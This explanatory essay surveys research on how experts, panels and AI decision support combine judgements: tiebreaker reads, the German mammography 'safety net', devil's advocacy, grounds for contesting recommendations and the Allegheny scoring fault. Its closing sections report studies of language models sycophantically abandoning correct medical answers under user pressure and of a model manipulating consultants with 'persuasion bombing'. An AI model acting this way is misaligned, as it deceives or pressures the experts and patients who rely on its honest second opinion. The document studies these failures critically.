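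Reluctance is probably the easier fault to change, since managers can tell people to defer more. In the example, a person who adopted 85% of right advice and 73% of wrong advice would have almost the same d′ and match the tiebreaker design's accuracy of 0.857. But she would abandon nearly three-quarters of her correct objections, and nobody would know about them unless someone had recorded her first judgements. The tiebreaker design overrules about half of the correct objections and keeps a record of them all.

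### What the second expert costs

The tiebreaker design needs a second expert in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and would need one in 29% of cases in the worked example with independent errors. This is a large expense for a department that now has one radiologist read each scan, but the design could save money for a department that already pays for two readings.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the tiebreaker design with a vote among three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. On six datasets, the design used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. This is partly because people tend to share more errors with one another than with a machine, so replacing one voter with a machine can make the votes more independent. If the machine shares nearly all the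 experts' errors, the design can't outperform both the vote and the machine alone.

The tiebreaker's accuracy also matters. In *Beyond AI advice*, people in the bottom third for unaided accuracy gained 17 points over the advice workflow when the tiebreaker came from the top third, but lost about a point when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. This favours giving the role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. The design also needs people who are better than chance. When the machine explained its advice, the advice workflow beat the tiebreaker design in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, which people working alone spotted only 51% of the time.

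### Combining ranked diagnoses

Many medical questions have more than two possible answers, so a tiebreaker may agree with neither the first doctor nor the machine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, dealt with this by combining ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They combined 40,762 lists that physicians had written for 2,133 case descriptions with lists that five language models had generated from the same descriptions.

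Software first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored each diagnosis 1/r, where r was its position on a list, multiplied the score by a weight that reflected the accuracy of the source, and added the results across lists. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia first and histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, second, while a model lists histoplasmosis first and pneumonia third. With equal weights, histoplasmosis scores 1 + ½ = 1.5 and pneumonia 1 + ⅓ = 1.33. Histoplasmosis ranks first, but the physician's preferred diagnosis remains on the list for the treating doctor to consider.

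Groups that combined physicians and models outperformed single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. Even the least accurate model generally helped a little. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors, since physicians often had the right diagnosis when the models failed. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which far more capable systems have since replaced, so physicians may now have less to add on written cases. But everybody worked from the same text, so the study could not measure the value of context missing from it.

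### The German "safety net"

The best evidence from everyday practice on alerts comes from Germany's breast screening programme, where two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed the introduction of AI at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

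Radiologists who used the AI's viewer read unmarked mammograms. If they called an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the "safety net" showed an alert and the suspicious region. They then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Examinations that at least one radiologist reported with the AI viewer | 260,739 |
| AI rating high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
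| Radiologist had called the examination normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed after an accepted alert | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, so they did not simply defer. About one in five accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, 204 in total. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers planned two to three years of follow-up, which could show whether the radiologists' dissent had spared women needless tests or delayed the discovery of cancers.

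The alerts apply only to examinations that the AI considered suspicious. For those it considered clearly unsuspicious, radiologists saw a "normal" tag in their worklist before they read the images, as in the recommendation-first workflow. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias to reduce needless recalls. Even so, 8,032 tagged examinations went to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancers that radiologists would have missed if they had always followed the tag.

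After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so the study was not randomised. Some used the viewer mainly for examinations tagged as normal, which forced the researchers to change their planned analysis. Researchers from Vara, the company that sells the software, took part in the study. Because the comparison covers the tags and the alerts together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from letting radiologists judge first.

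The PRAIM alert goes back to the radiologist who has just called the mammogram normal, so it works only if she is willing to reconsider. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, instead used the AI as an additional reader after the usual two and sent the cases it flagged to arbitration. This found additional cancers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested an independent AI reader within the German programme too. Arbitration means no radiologist has to overrule herself, but somebody else has to read the mammogram again.

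## Protecting minority views when a group decides with a machine

Tiebreakers and arbitration let experts judge a case separately, but many important decisions are made in meetings. Germany's breast screening programme sends disputed mammograms to a consensus conference, and panels of professionals decide on parole, cancer treatment and whether a child can stay with her parents. A panel member who disagrees with the machine may also have to disagree with her colleagues.

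### How a recommendation can act in a meeting

Suppose five professionals are deciding whether a child should return home, and software has rated the risk of serious harm as high. The rating could anchor the first speaker. If the chair opens with "the score is high, so I'm against it", the others will respond to her position instead of setting out their own.

The rating could also act as an extra vote. If two members are for the return, two are against it and one is undecided, the undecided member may side with the software because its rating breaks the tie. A panel that regularly settles ties this way is only as accurate as the software on those cases, and cases that divide experts may be hard for the software too.

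Finally, members could wrongly infer that their colleagues reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose one member puts the chance of serious harm at 10%, and a high score doubles the odds, which should raise her estimate to about 18%. But if three colleagues say they are worried, and she assumes each has separate evidence as strong as the score, she will multiply the odds by eight and arrive at 47%. If all three were worried only because of the score, she has counted it three times.

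*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on anchoring and the extra vote. In the study, 326 online workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Of the workers, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 small groups that discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on an answer.

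Groups gave the same answer as the tool more often than individuals did, whether the tool was right or wrong. Groups were not significantly more or less accurate than individuals, but they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Their accuracy also differed less between Black and white defendants.

Chiang and colleagues found in the chat logs that group members used the recommendation as a starting point for their own answers and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. This doesn't show that either use caused the groups to follow the tool more. An experimenter could test that by hiding the recommendation from the first speaker, or by revealing it only after a tied vote. Members may also mistake repeated use of one score for independent agreement, but this is still conjecture.

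The experiment also didn't record what members thought about those cases beforehand, so in some of the matches they may already have agreed with the tool. In other cases, groups may have followed the tool because they couldn't move on until everybody agreed, and its answer was easy to settle on.

A mixed panel doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Groups whose members judged defendants in different ways followed the tool less often, but they were no more accurate.

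### When several machines agree

If a panel consults several AI systems, their agreement might put pressure on a member who disagrees. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to one, three or five AI advisors. The participants were 348 workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and the tasks required no expertise. They worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave in a meeting.

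Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 around 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They gave a first answer, saw each advisor's prediction with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. The advisors were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of cases. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

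Accuracy was higher with three advisors than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisors made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

With three advisors, either all agreed or one dissented. The table gives the correction rate for wrong first answers and the loss rate for right ones. The majority's answer counts as the advice.

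| Task | Correction rate, all agree | Correction rate, one dissents | Loss rate, all agree | Loss rate, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| **Reoffending** | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| **Dating** | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When one advisor dissented, participants abandoned right answers about half as often, but the rate at which they corrected wrong answers fell by nearly as much. The dissent therefore made them more cautious about following the majority, but not much better at judging whether it was right.

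Unanimous advice was persuasive even when it was wrong. In the reoffending and dating tasks, participants gave way to a unanimous panel at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The rates for wrong panels are based on few cases because the advisors were rarely all wrong together, which is also why following a unanimous panel was usually a good strategy.

When there were five advisors, a single dissent reduced switching to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. When the advisors split three to two, participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones on any task, and participants became less confident on two of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload.

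Some evidence supports that explanation. If equally accurate advisors made independent mistakes, opposing votes would cancel out, and a three-to-two majority would be exactly as informative as a two-to-one majority. Yet participants became more accurate after a two-to-one split and not after a three-to-two split. However, the advisors had all learned from the same data, so the three-to-two splits may have occurred on the hardest cases. The experimenters didn't assign the level of agreement at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of a dissent from the difficulty of the case.

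Some participants described social pressure. One wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." Others said they had treated the majority as evidence, which is reasonable if the advisors are independent. The three advisors had faces, names and a conversational tone for 88 of the 348 participants, but this made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or how often they followed the advice.

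### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and Delphi

Long before language models, organisations had procedures for bringing disagreement into group decisions. Devil's advocacy makes criticism somebody's job:

1. The group drafts a decision and writes down the assumptions behind it.
2. One member, or a small team, looks for faults in the draft, whether or not they personally agree with it.
3. The group answers the criticisms or changes the draft, and repeats the exercise if serious objections remain.

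Dialectical inquiry asks for a complete alternative as well as criticism:

1. One half of the group writes a plan and lists its assumptions.
2. The other half assumes the opposite and builds the best plan it can on that basis.
3. Both halves debate the assumptions, agree on which ones hold up, and write a joint plan based on those.

For example, the plan to return the child home might assume that her mother will continue treatment, while the counterplan would assume that she will stop. The group then debates evidence about the mother's treatment, which the software may not have, instead of whether the risk score is "high".

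In the Delphi method, the experts don't meet at all:

1. A coordinator asks each expert privately for an estimate and reasons.
2. The coordinator sends everybody a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their estimates if they wish, and those far from the middle explain why.
4. The coordinator repeats the rounds until the answers settle, then reports the middle estimate and the remaining spread.

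Anonymity means that a junior expert doesn't have to contradict a senior one in person. But experts may still move towards the middle to fit in, and the loss of diversity can make the group's estimate worse. Asking experts for their reasons makes it easier to see whether anyone has learned anything between rounds.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged plan. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. But the advocate has to argue for something she may not believe, and Charlan Nemeth and her co-workers found in 2001 that this works less well than sincere dissent. Chiang, Lu and colleagues likewise write in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024) that dissent is most powerful when it is sincere, and that role-play has difficulty reproducing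 this. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that the role can threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group.

One reply is that a chair can't assign sincere dissent. When nobody objects openly, the choice is between assigning a devil's advocate and having no dissent, and Schwenk's result suggests that assigned dissent is better. The chair can also combine the two. If members have written down their views privately, the chair will know whether somebody really disagrees, and can invite volunteers to argue against the draft. A sincere dissenter can then speak without having to justify raising an objection.

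### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model could take the role so that no member has to risk their standing in the group. Chiang and colleagues tested this in their 2024 experiment with 350 online participants in 120 groups, again on predictions of reoffending. Each member first made a private prediction. The group then saw an AI recommendation and discussed the case. Afterward, members could revise their answers, and the majority decided.

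Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5-turbo argued against either the AI's recommendation or the answer most members first gave. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or responded to members throughout the discussion.

Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that argued against the AI and responded to members made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations on a scale that adjusts for the difficulty of each case (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because if none of the four versions had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still show a significant gain about one time in ten.

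The experimenters also didn't find that the devil's advocates changed how often groups followed wrong recommendations, so having one doesn't necessarily protect against over-reliance. The version that posted criticisms of the AI only at the start may have made groups follow right recommendations more often (p = 0.062), perhaps because having to defend a good recommendation helps a group find out why it is good.

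An advocate that argued against the majority of members had no significant effect on how appropriately groups used the AI. The most accurate groups had an advocate that challenged the AI and responded to participants, but these participants rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. An organisation that chose between these designs by staff preference might reject the most accurate one.

A language model instructed to disagree doesn't solve Nemeth's problem either, because the objection still doesn't come from someone who believes it. The model also can't supply a fact that only a group member knows. It may be more useful for getting members to share what they know.

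In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four that everyone saw and two that no one else saw. Each person's ratings pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling its ratings. This kind of task is called a hidden profile, and groups often fail at it because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

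GPT-5 read the chat in two-thirds of the groups. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for an alternative when members seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups when the model wrote to the whole group, in 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately, and in 15 of 46 without it.

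This is a large gain, but it's unclear how much of it came from devil's advocacy, because the model used all three techniques. Groups shared more of their private information about the best candidate when the model wrote to everyone, averaging 2.3 ratings compared with 1.7 without the model. When it wrote to members privately, the average was 1.9, which was not a significant increase.

The measure of success also favours agreement, because a group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of their gain may come from persuading the last member rather than from better information. In this task the last member to agree was often wrong, but on a real panel that person may be the only one who knows a relevant fact, such as a biopsy result.

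### Speaking for a junior member

An AI devil's advocate can also make a human dissenter feel less alone. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a junior participant said after working with one, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to save the effort and decide without the AI.

A model could go further and present the junior member's objection as its own, an idea also proposed in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025). *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", chosen at random, and discussed questions such as which employee to promote.

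In one condition, the model regularly posted its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also send the model a private message, which it rephrased and posted without identifying the source. Because the model still posted its own counterarguments, the seniors couldn't tell which messages came from their colleague. An ordinary anonymous suggestion box would have shown them that somebody in the room disagreed.

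The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. Rephrasing the juniors' messages led them to participate more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had expected. Each group had only one junior, so these findings are based on 24 people.

A possible reason is that if the seniors dismiss the model's message, the junior has to watch them dismiss her view and can't defend it without revealing that it is hers. The group also loses information, because if the model's message is a question about whether a marked region might be a scar, nobody knows that a colleague has read about the biopsy, so nobody asks her about it. Hiding the source protects the dissenter but removes the main reason to take her seriously, and Lee and colleagues warn that such systems could lead groups to discount human dissent.

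### A procedure for a panel

These findings suggest a simple order of work for a panel that uses decision support:

1. Each member privately writes down her view, how sure she is, and her main reasons. At this point neither the software nor a senior colleague can have anchored her.
2. The chair reads out the reasons without names, and the members discuss them. The chair asks what each person knows that the others may not, because groups tend to spend their time on shared information.
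3. The chair reveals the recommendation, and the members compare it with the reasons they have already discussed. Nobody can use it as an opening position, and members who cite it can't appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.
4. Each member votes again in private, and anyone who has changed her mind writes a sentence explaining why. She can maintain her objection without having to defend it in front of everyone, and the panel can see what moved people.

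None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. The groups in the 2024 devil's advocate experiment began with private predictions, but they saw the recommendation before their discussion. Delaying the recommendation until after the discussion has a drawback, because members who have just reached an agreement may be reluctant to reconsider. In Fogliato's experiment, the veterinary radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's changed them in only about 5% of the cases where the two conflicted. If the software is much more accurate than the panel, that reluctance could do more harm than anchoring would.

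Voting only at the start and end of a meeting can't show whether the discussion or the software's recommendation changed people's minds. Suppose a panel votes three to two for returning a child home at the start and five to nothing against it at the end. The panel could also hold a quick private vote just before the chair reveals the recommendation. If that vote is four to one for returning the child, the recommendation probably changed four people's votes. If it is already five to nothing against, the recommendation changed nobody's vote. The extra vote takes a minute and is worth adding when the panel wants to know how much it depends on the software.

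Private votes give only limited protection on a small panel. Lee and colleagues point out that anonymous feedback often fails in small groups because an unusual opinion reveals who holds it. If only one member has visited the family, everybody will know who wrote that the mother has stopped her treatment. Before members write anything, the chair should tell them that their colleagues may recognise their reasons. The chair should also let them choose whether to have a reason read out, raise it themselves, or put it in a formal minority report.

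## Challenging a recommendation and flagging missing context

A panel member who votes against the software's recommendation, or a radiologist who overrides it on her own, usually has to explain to somebody what is wrong with it. A colleague can check a specific objection, such as "The marked region is a biopsy scar," against the patient's record, but can't check a bare "I disagree."

### Five grounds for a challenge

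A recommendation can be wrong for different reasons, and each calls for a different response. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses most of the examples in this table. Huang and Grote write about people who contest fully automated decisions about themselves, but an expert who disagrees with software can object on the same grounds.

| Ground | Example | Response |
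|---|---|---|
| **An input is wrong** | A bank's system refuses a mortgage because its figures for the applicant's debts are out of date | Correct the figures and run the system again |
| **A relevant fact is missing** | Software marks a scar as suspicious because nobody gave it the biopsy report | Judge how far the fact changes the probability |
| **The case is unlike those the system was built for** | A tool predicts fatigue from a vegan diet, but the patient has a blood disorder that reverses the usual link | Set the prediction aside and judge the case without it |
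| **The reasons were weighed badly** | A hiring program rejects an applicant over a personality test that has little to do with the job | Check the weight against the results of many cases |
| **The system pursues the wrong goal** | A program predicts patients' costs, but the hospital wants to find the sickest | Take the objection to whoever chose the goal |

A wrong input is the easiest of these to correct, because the bank can rerun the application with the right figures. If the result changes, the decision should too. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a bank which refused to change its decision would be questioning the model it relies on. But the applicant can object only if she sees the figures. Huang and Grote therefore recommend asking people to confirm their records, rather than relying on an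 explanation of the decision to mention the faulty entry. A hospital can similarly list the software's inputs next to its recommendation for doctors to check.

The fatigue tool in Huang and Grote's example has learned that vegans tend to get less iron, which can cause anaemia and so fatigue. Their vegan patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the tool is right about 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%. His diagnosis is also missing from the tool's information, so the grounds for challenging the recommendation and for flagging missing context overlap. But while a radiologist who learns about a biopsy can start from the software's estimate and adjust it, the thalassaemia removes the reason for the fatigue prediction altogether.

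It is harder to prove that a model weighed information badly, because popular methods of explaining a model can reveal an error near a case without showing that the model decided that case wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score x between 0 and 1, the true chance of repayment equals x, and the bank lends when the chance is above 50%. Its model is faulty and predicts 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for higher ones. For an applicant with a score of 0.6, the model predicts an 80% chance, and an explanation of the model would reveal that a better score would lower this prediction, which makes no sense. Lending to her is still the right decision, because her true chance is 60%.

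They suggest that a better test is to train many models that are equally accurate and equally defensible. If 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept her, at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. The bank has no reason to think its model is more likely than the others to be right about her, so there is at least a 30% chance that it has misjudged her. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and a split like this is enough for a review.

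An expert who objects to a program's goal can override its recommendation for one patient, but the next patient will get the same kind of recommendation. For example, an expert may object that a program predicts patients' costs instead of their needs. A patient who can't get to a doctor may be very ill but cost very little. Correcting her record won't make the program predict her needs, because only the people responsible for the program can change what it predicts.

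### Why missing context is the strongest ground

The developers of a model usually decide what information it will use before anyone applies it to a case. A doctor or caseworker can take in whatever turns up. Freiesleben and colleagues call a new fact "overruling evidence" if taking it into account reverses the decision. Let X be the features the model uses, E the additional feature and τ the probability above which the organisation acts. The fact is overruling evidence when

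P(Y = 1 | X = x) and P(Y = 1 | X = x, E = e)

fall on opposite sides of τ, where Y = 1 means that the person has the condition in question.

Suppose the software puts a woman's chance of cancer at 10%, and the hospital recalls women above 3%. Her record shows a biopsy scar at the spot the software marked. Suppose also that, among women with such marks, a scar at the marked spot is five times as common in women without cancer as in women with it. Her odds of cancer then fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 45, and the probability to about 2.2%, so the hospital should not recall her.

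That calculation doesn't depend on how the software works. The radiologist doesn't have to claim that the software is faulty, since 10% may be exactly right based on the image alone. A colleague can also check the fact. A challenge to a wrong input has some of these advantages and is easier to settle. However, a hospital can eliminate most wrong inputs by keeping better records, while it can't give a model every fact that might matter.

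The radiologist needs to know how much the scar should change the estimate, which the software can't provide. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers rarely have a model that includes the new fact, so in practice the two sides negotiate over its importance. The figure of five in the example would have to come from research or experience, and she could get it wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that decisions using both X and E are wrong no more often than decisions using X alone, provided that both use the best possible probabilities. As stated, the result is guaranteed only when τ is 50%. For example, if the software gives each of 1,000 women a 2% probability of cancer, the hospital recalls none of them and misses 20 cancers. A further fact then divides them into 250 women with an 8% probability and 750 with a probability of zero. The hospital recalls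 the 250 and finds all 20 cancers, but it also recalls 230 healthy women, so wrong decisions rise from 20 to 230.

Using the missing context is still an improvement if errors are weighted by the harm they do. A hospital with a threshold of 3% in effect treats a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a needless recall, and with that weighting the harm falls from about 650 units to 230.

### Testing the condition on cost

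The principle behind the proof is that more evidence can't make decisions worse on average when the cost of information is negligible. In a busy clinic it often isn't. Let s be the chance that a search turns up a fact that reverses the decision, G the benefit of the reversal and L the cost of searching. The search is worthwhile if

sG > L

Suppose reading a patient's old records takes ten minutes, and avoiding a needless recall saves three hours. Reading the records saves time overall only if it avoids a recall more than once in every 18 searches. If the radiologist reads every patient's records and one search in 50 avoids a recall, the average saving is 3.6 minutes per search, which is less than the ten minutes spent. If the radiologist searches only when the mark looks as if it could be a scar, and one search in ten avoids a recall, the average saving is 18 minutes.

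If she already knows about the biopsy, she doesn't have to search for it. She still has to write it down, and someone may have to check it, but that might take only a minute or two. The condition that reporting takes little effort is therefore close to true for facts experts already know, and often false for facts they would have to look for. An organisation should make it very easy to report known facts, and ask for a search only where experience shows that searches are worthwhile.

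Another problem with selective searching is that a radiologist who opens the old records only when she wants to dismiss a mark will find reasons to dismiss marks but never reasons to worry about an unmarked scan. The proof compares using the extra feature in every case with never using it, so it doesn't apply to someone who looks only when she dislikes the answer. A clinic can reduce this problem by choosing in advance in which cases to search the records, including some where the expert and the software agree.

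### The Allegheny scoring fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-protection staff wrong scores while they had relevant information available. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores, an experiment no agency could ethically run on purpose.

Call workers decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be neglected or abused. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on predictions of whether the agency would later remove the child from home and whether someone would report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

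Because of the fault, some database queries returned zeros instead of information about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those that staff had seen. Most were the same or close. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 about which staff had a real choice.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and wrongly labelled cases is larger than nine points. The gap was wider still when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated score and around 30% of the rest. After those investigations, the agency offered services to more than half of the families with an underestimated score, compared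 with 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They also investigated most of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory. Some of those children may have needed an investigation anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of cases overall.

The study doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who relied mainly on the caller's account and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. But staff didn't ignore the tool. Among cases whose recalculated score was high enough for the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. The comparison also treats the recalculated score as correct, but that score is only a prediction, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that staff didn't visit.

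De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the county's records and hear the call, and that they had learned the job without a score. Someone hired after the county adopted the tool might not do as well. The researchers also wonder whether displaying the tool's inputs would have exposed the fault or encouraged workers to trust the display and stop checking the original records.

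The overrides protected individual families, but the county could not learn from them alone what was wrong. If workers had written "the records show three earlier reports, but the score is low" a few dozen times, someone might have traced the incorrect zeros sooner.

### Reminding experts what the system can't see

To report missing context, an expert has to know what information the system already has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which call workers were unsure which information their tool used. A worker who doesn't know may count the same information twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study did.

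Holstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to remind people which facts a model lacks. They asked 664 people recruited online to predict house sale prices with the help of a simple model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, three of which the model lacked: the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. One group got no reminder, another learned at the start which facts the model lacked, and a third also saw those facts highlighted for every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, saw the true price after each one, and then predicted 12 more without feedback.

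The repeated reminders led participants with more experience of house-hunting to rely more on a combination of the model's price and the three missing facts, when they would otherwise have tended to use their own approach. But neither kind of reminder made predictions significantly more accurate, and the single reminder at the start made less experienced participants less accurate.

The reminders may have helped little because people had little left to learn. In all three groups they beat the model, by about $17,800 per house on average, and 80% mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. With only eight facts on the screen and practice with feedback, they could work out what the model left out. A caseworker with hundreds of items in a file and no feedback for years can't do that, so reminders might help her more, though the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

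A missing fact may make little difference to a model's accuracy. Adding the quality of materials to the house-price model would have raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but adding the type of heating would have raised it by only 0.8. Heating predicts prices well on its own, but the model could already infer most of that information from other facts, such as the age of the house. An expert who flags missing context should therefore ask whether the fact would add information that the model can't already infer. One participant who knew that the model lacked some facts concluded that its predictions were no help at all, which is under-reliance.

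### Language models that give way

Unlike a risk score, a language model can change its answer when a caseworker objects. If it does so when the objection contains no new evidence, the caseworker loses a second opinion and may mistake the model's agreement for independent support.

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. By 2023 they had found that even asking "Are you sure?" could make models abandon correct answers. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 500 health questions, each paired with a plausible false claim that a physician had checked. The user was presented as a layperson, nurse, medical student or physician, and cited no source, one invented source or several invented sources. The false claim came with the question in half of the trials and after the model's answer in the rest, which continued only if that answer was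 correct. With ten repetitions, there were 1.2 million trials.

Models abandoned a correct answer in 7.0% of the trials where the user challenged it, but adopted the false claim in 2.5% of the trials where the question included it.

| Challenge to a correct answer | Share of answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| From a layperson | 5.1% |
| From a nurse | 5.8% |
| From a medical student | 8.2% |
| From a physician | 9.0% |
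| With no source | 8.7% |
| With one invented source | 6.6% |
| With several invented sources | 5.7% |

Models gave way most often to physicians, who may rely on them for a second opinion at work. They also gave way more often to a challenge with no source than to one with invented sources, perhaps because the sources gave them something to examine. Ping and colleagues found that two of the models discussed the user's evidence more in their reasoning text when it came as a challenge than when it came with the question. When more than 40% of that text was about the model's own earlier answer, the model gave way about 77% of the time. This is only an association, and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

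The models differed widely, with GPT-OSS-120B abandoning 0.4% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B 14.1%, or 20.8% when the user claimed to be a physician. Supplying the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The study used the kind of questions patients ask, not hard clinical cases, and tested no leading commercial models. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

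Each user in that study objected only once. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) uses up to ten rounds of objections to test models that read medical images. It cites research in which many models gave in to the first few objections in medical conversations. It also reports that in general conversations, the rate at which models give in keeps rising over many rounds when the pressure adapts to their replies.

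Ping and colleagues tested only false challenges, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score but been useless to the radiologist with the biopsy report. A fair test would also include true challenges and report a correction rate and a loss rate like those for human experts. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests how many rounds of pressure from a patient a model withstands. Some versions include an instruction to ignore the user's later comments, opinions and corrections. Even if that instruction stops a model from yielding to false claims, hospitals shouldn't use it, because the model could also ignore comments that supply missing context.

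### Language models that argue back

A model's persistent arguments can also lead an expert to drop an objection. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's analysis, it intensified its arguments instead of reconsidering, with appeals to its credibility, logic and emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that the model also flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for.

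This evidence is weaker than the evidence on experts giving way. Ferrazzi and Smith give the number of consultants as 72 in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, perhaps because the study's researchers analysed conversations from only part of the group. Downes objects that the study used GPT-4 from 2023 and that its business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, nobody can count how many consultants gave up a correct view. The study is better evidence that models can pressure experts who challenge them than that experts yield to the pressure.

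Models may change their answers in one setting and defend them in another because people object in different ways. Ping's users asserted a rival answer, which a model can adopt, whereas the consultants checked facts and pointed out flaws, which invites a defence of the original answer. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the form of the objection while keeping the model and questions the same.

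In both cases the conversation can end in apparent agreement. A doctor who reads only the last message can't tell whether the model changed its answer to match hers or she changed hers to match the model's, or whether there was a good reason for the change.

### What a good reply to a challenge contains

A hospital can prevent much of this confusion by requiring a fixed form of reply. For the biopsy scar, it might look like this:

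| Part of the reply | Example |
|---|---|
| **Original answer** | Recall the patient: 10% chance of cancer |
| **New evidence** | A biopsy report from two years ago describes a scar at the marked spot |
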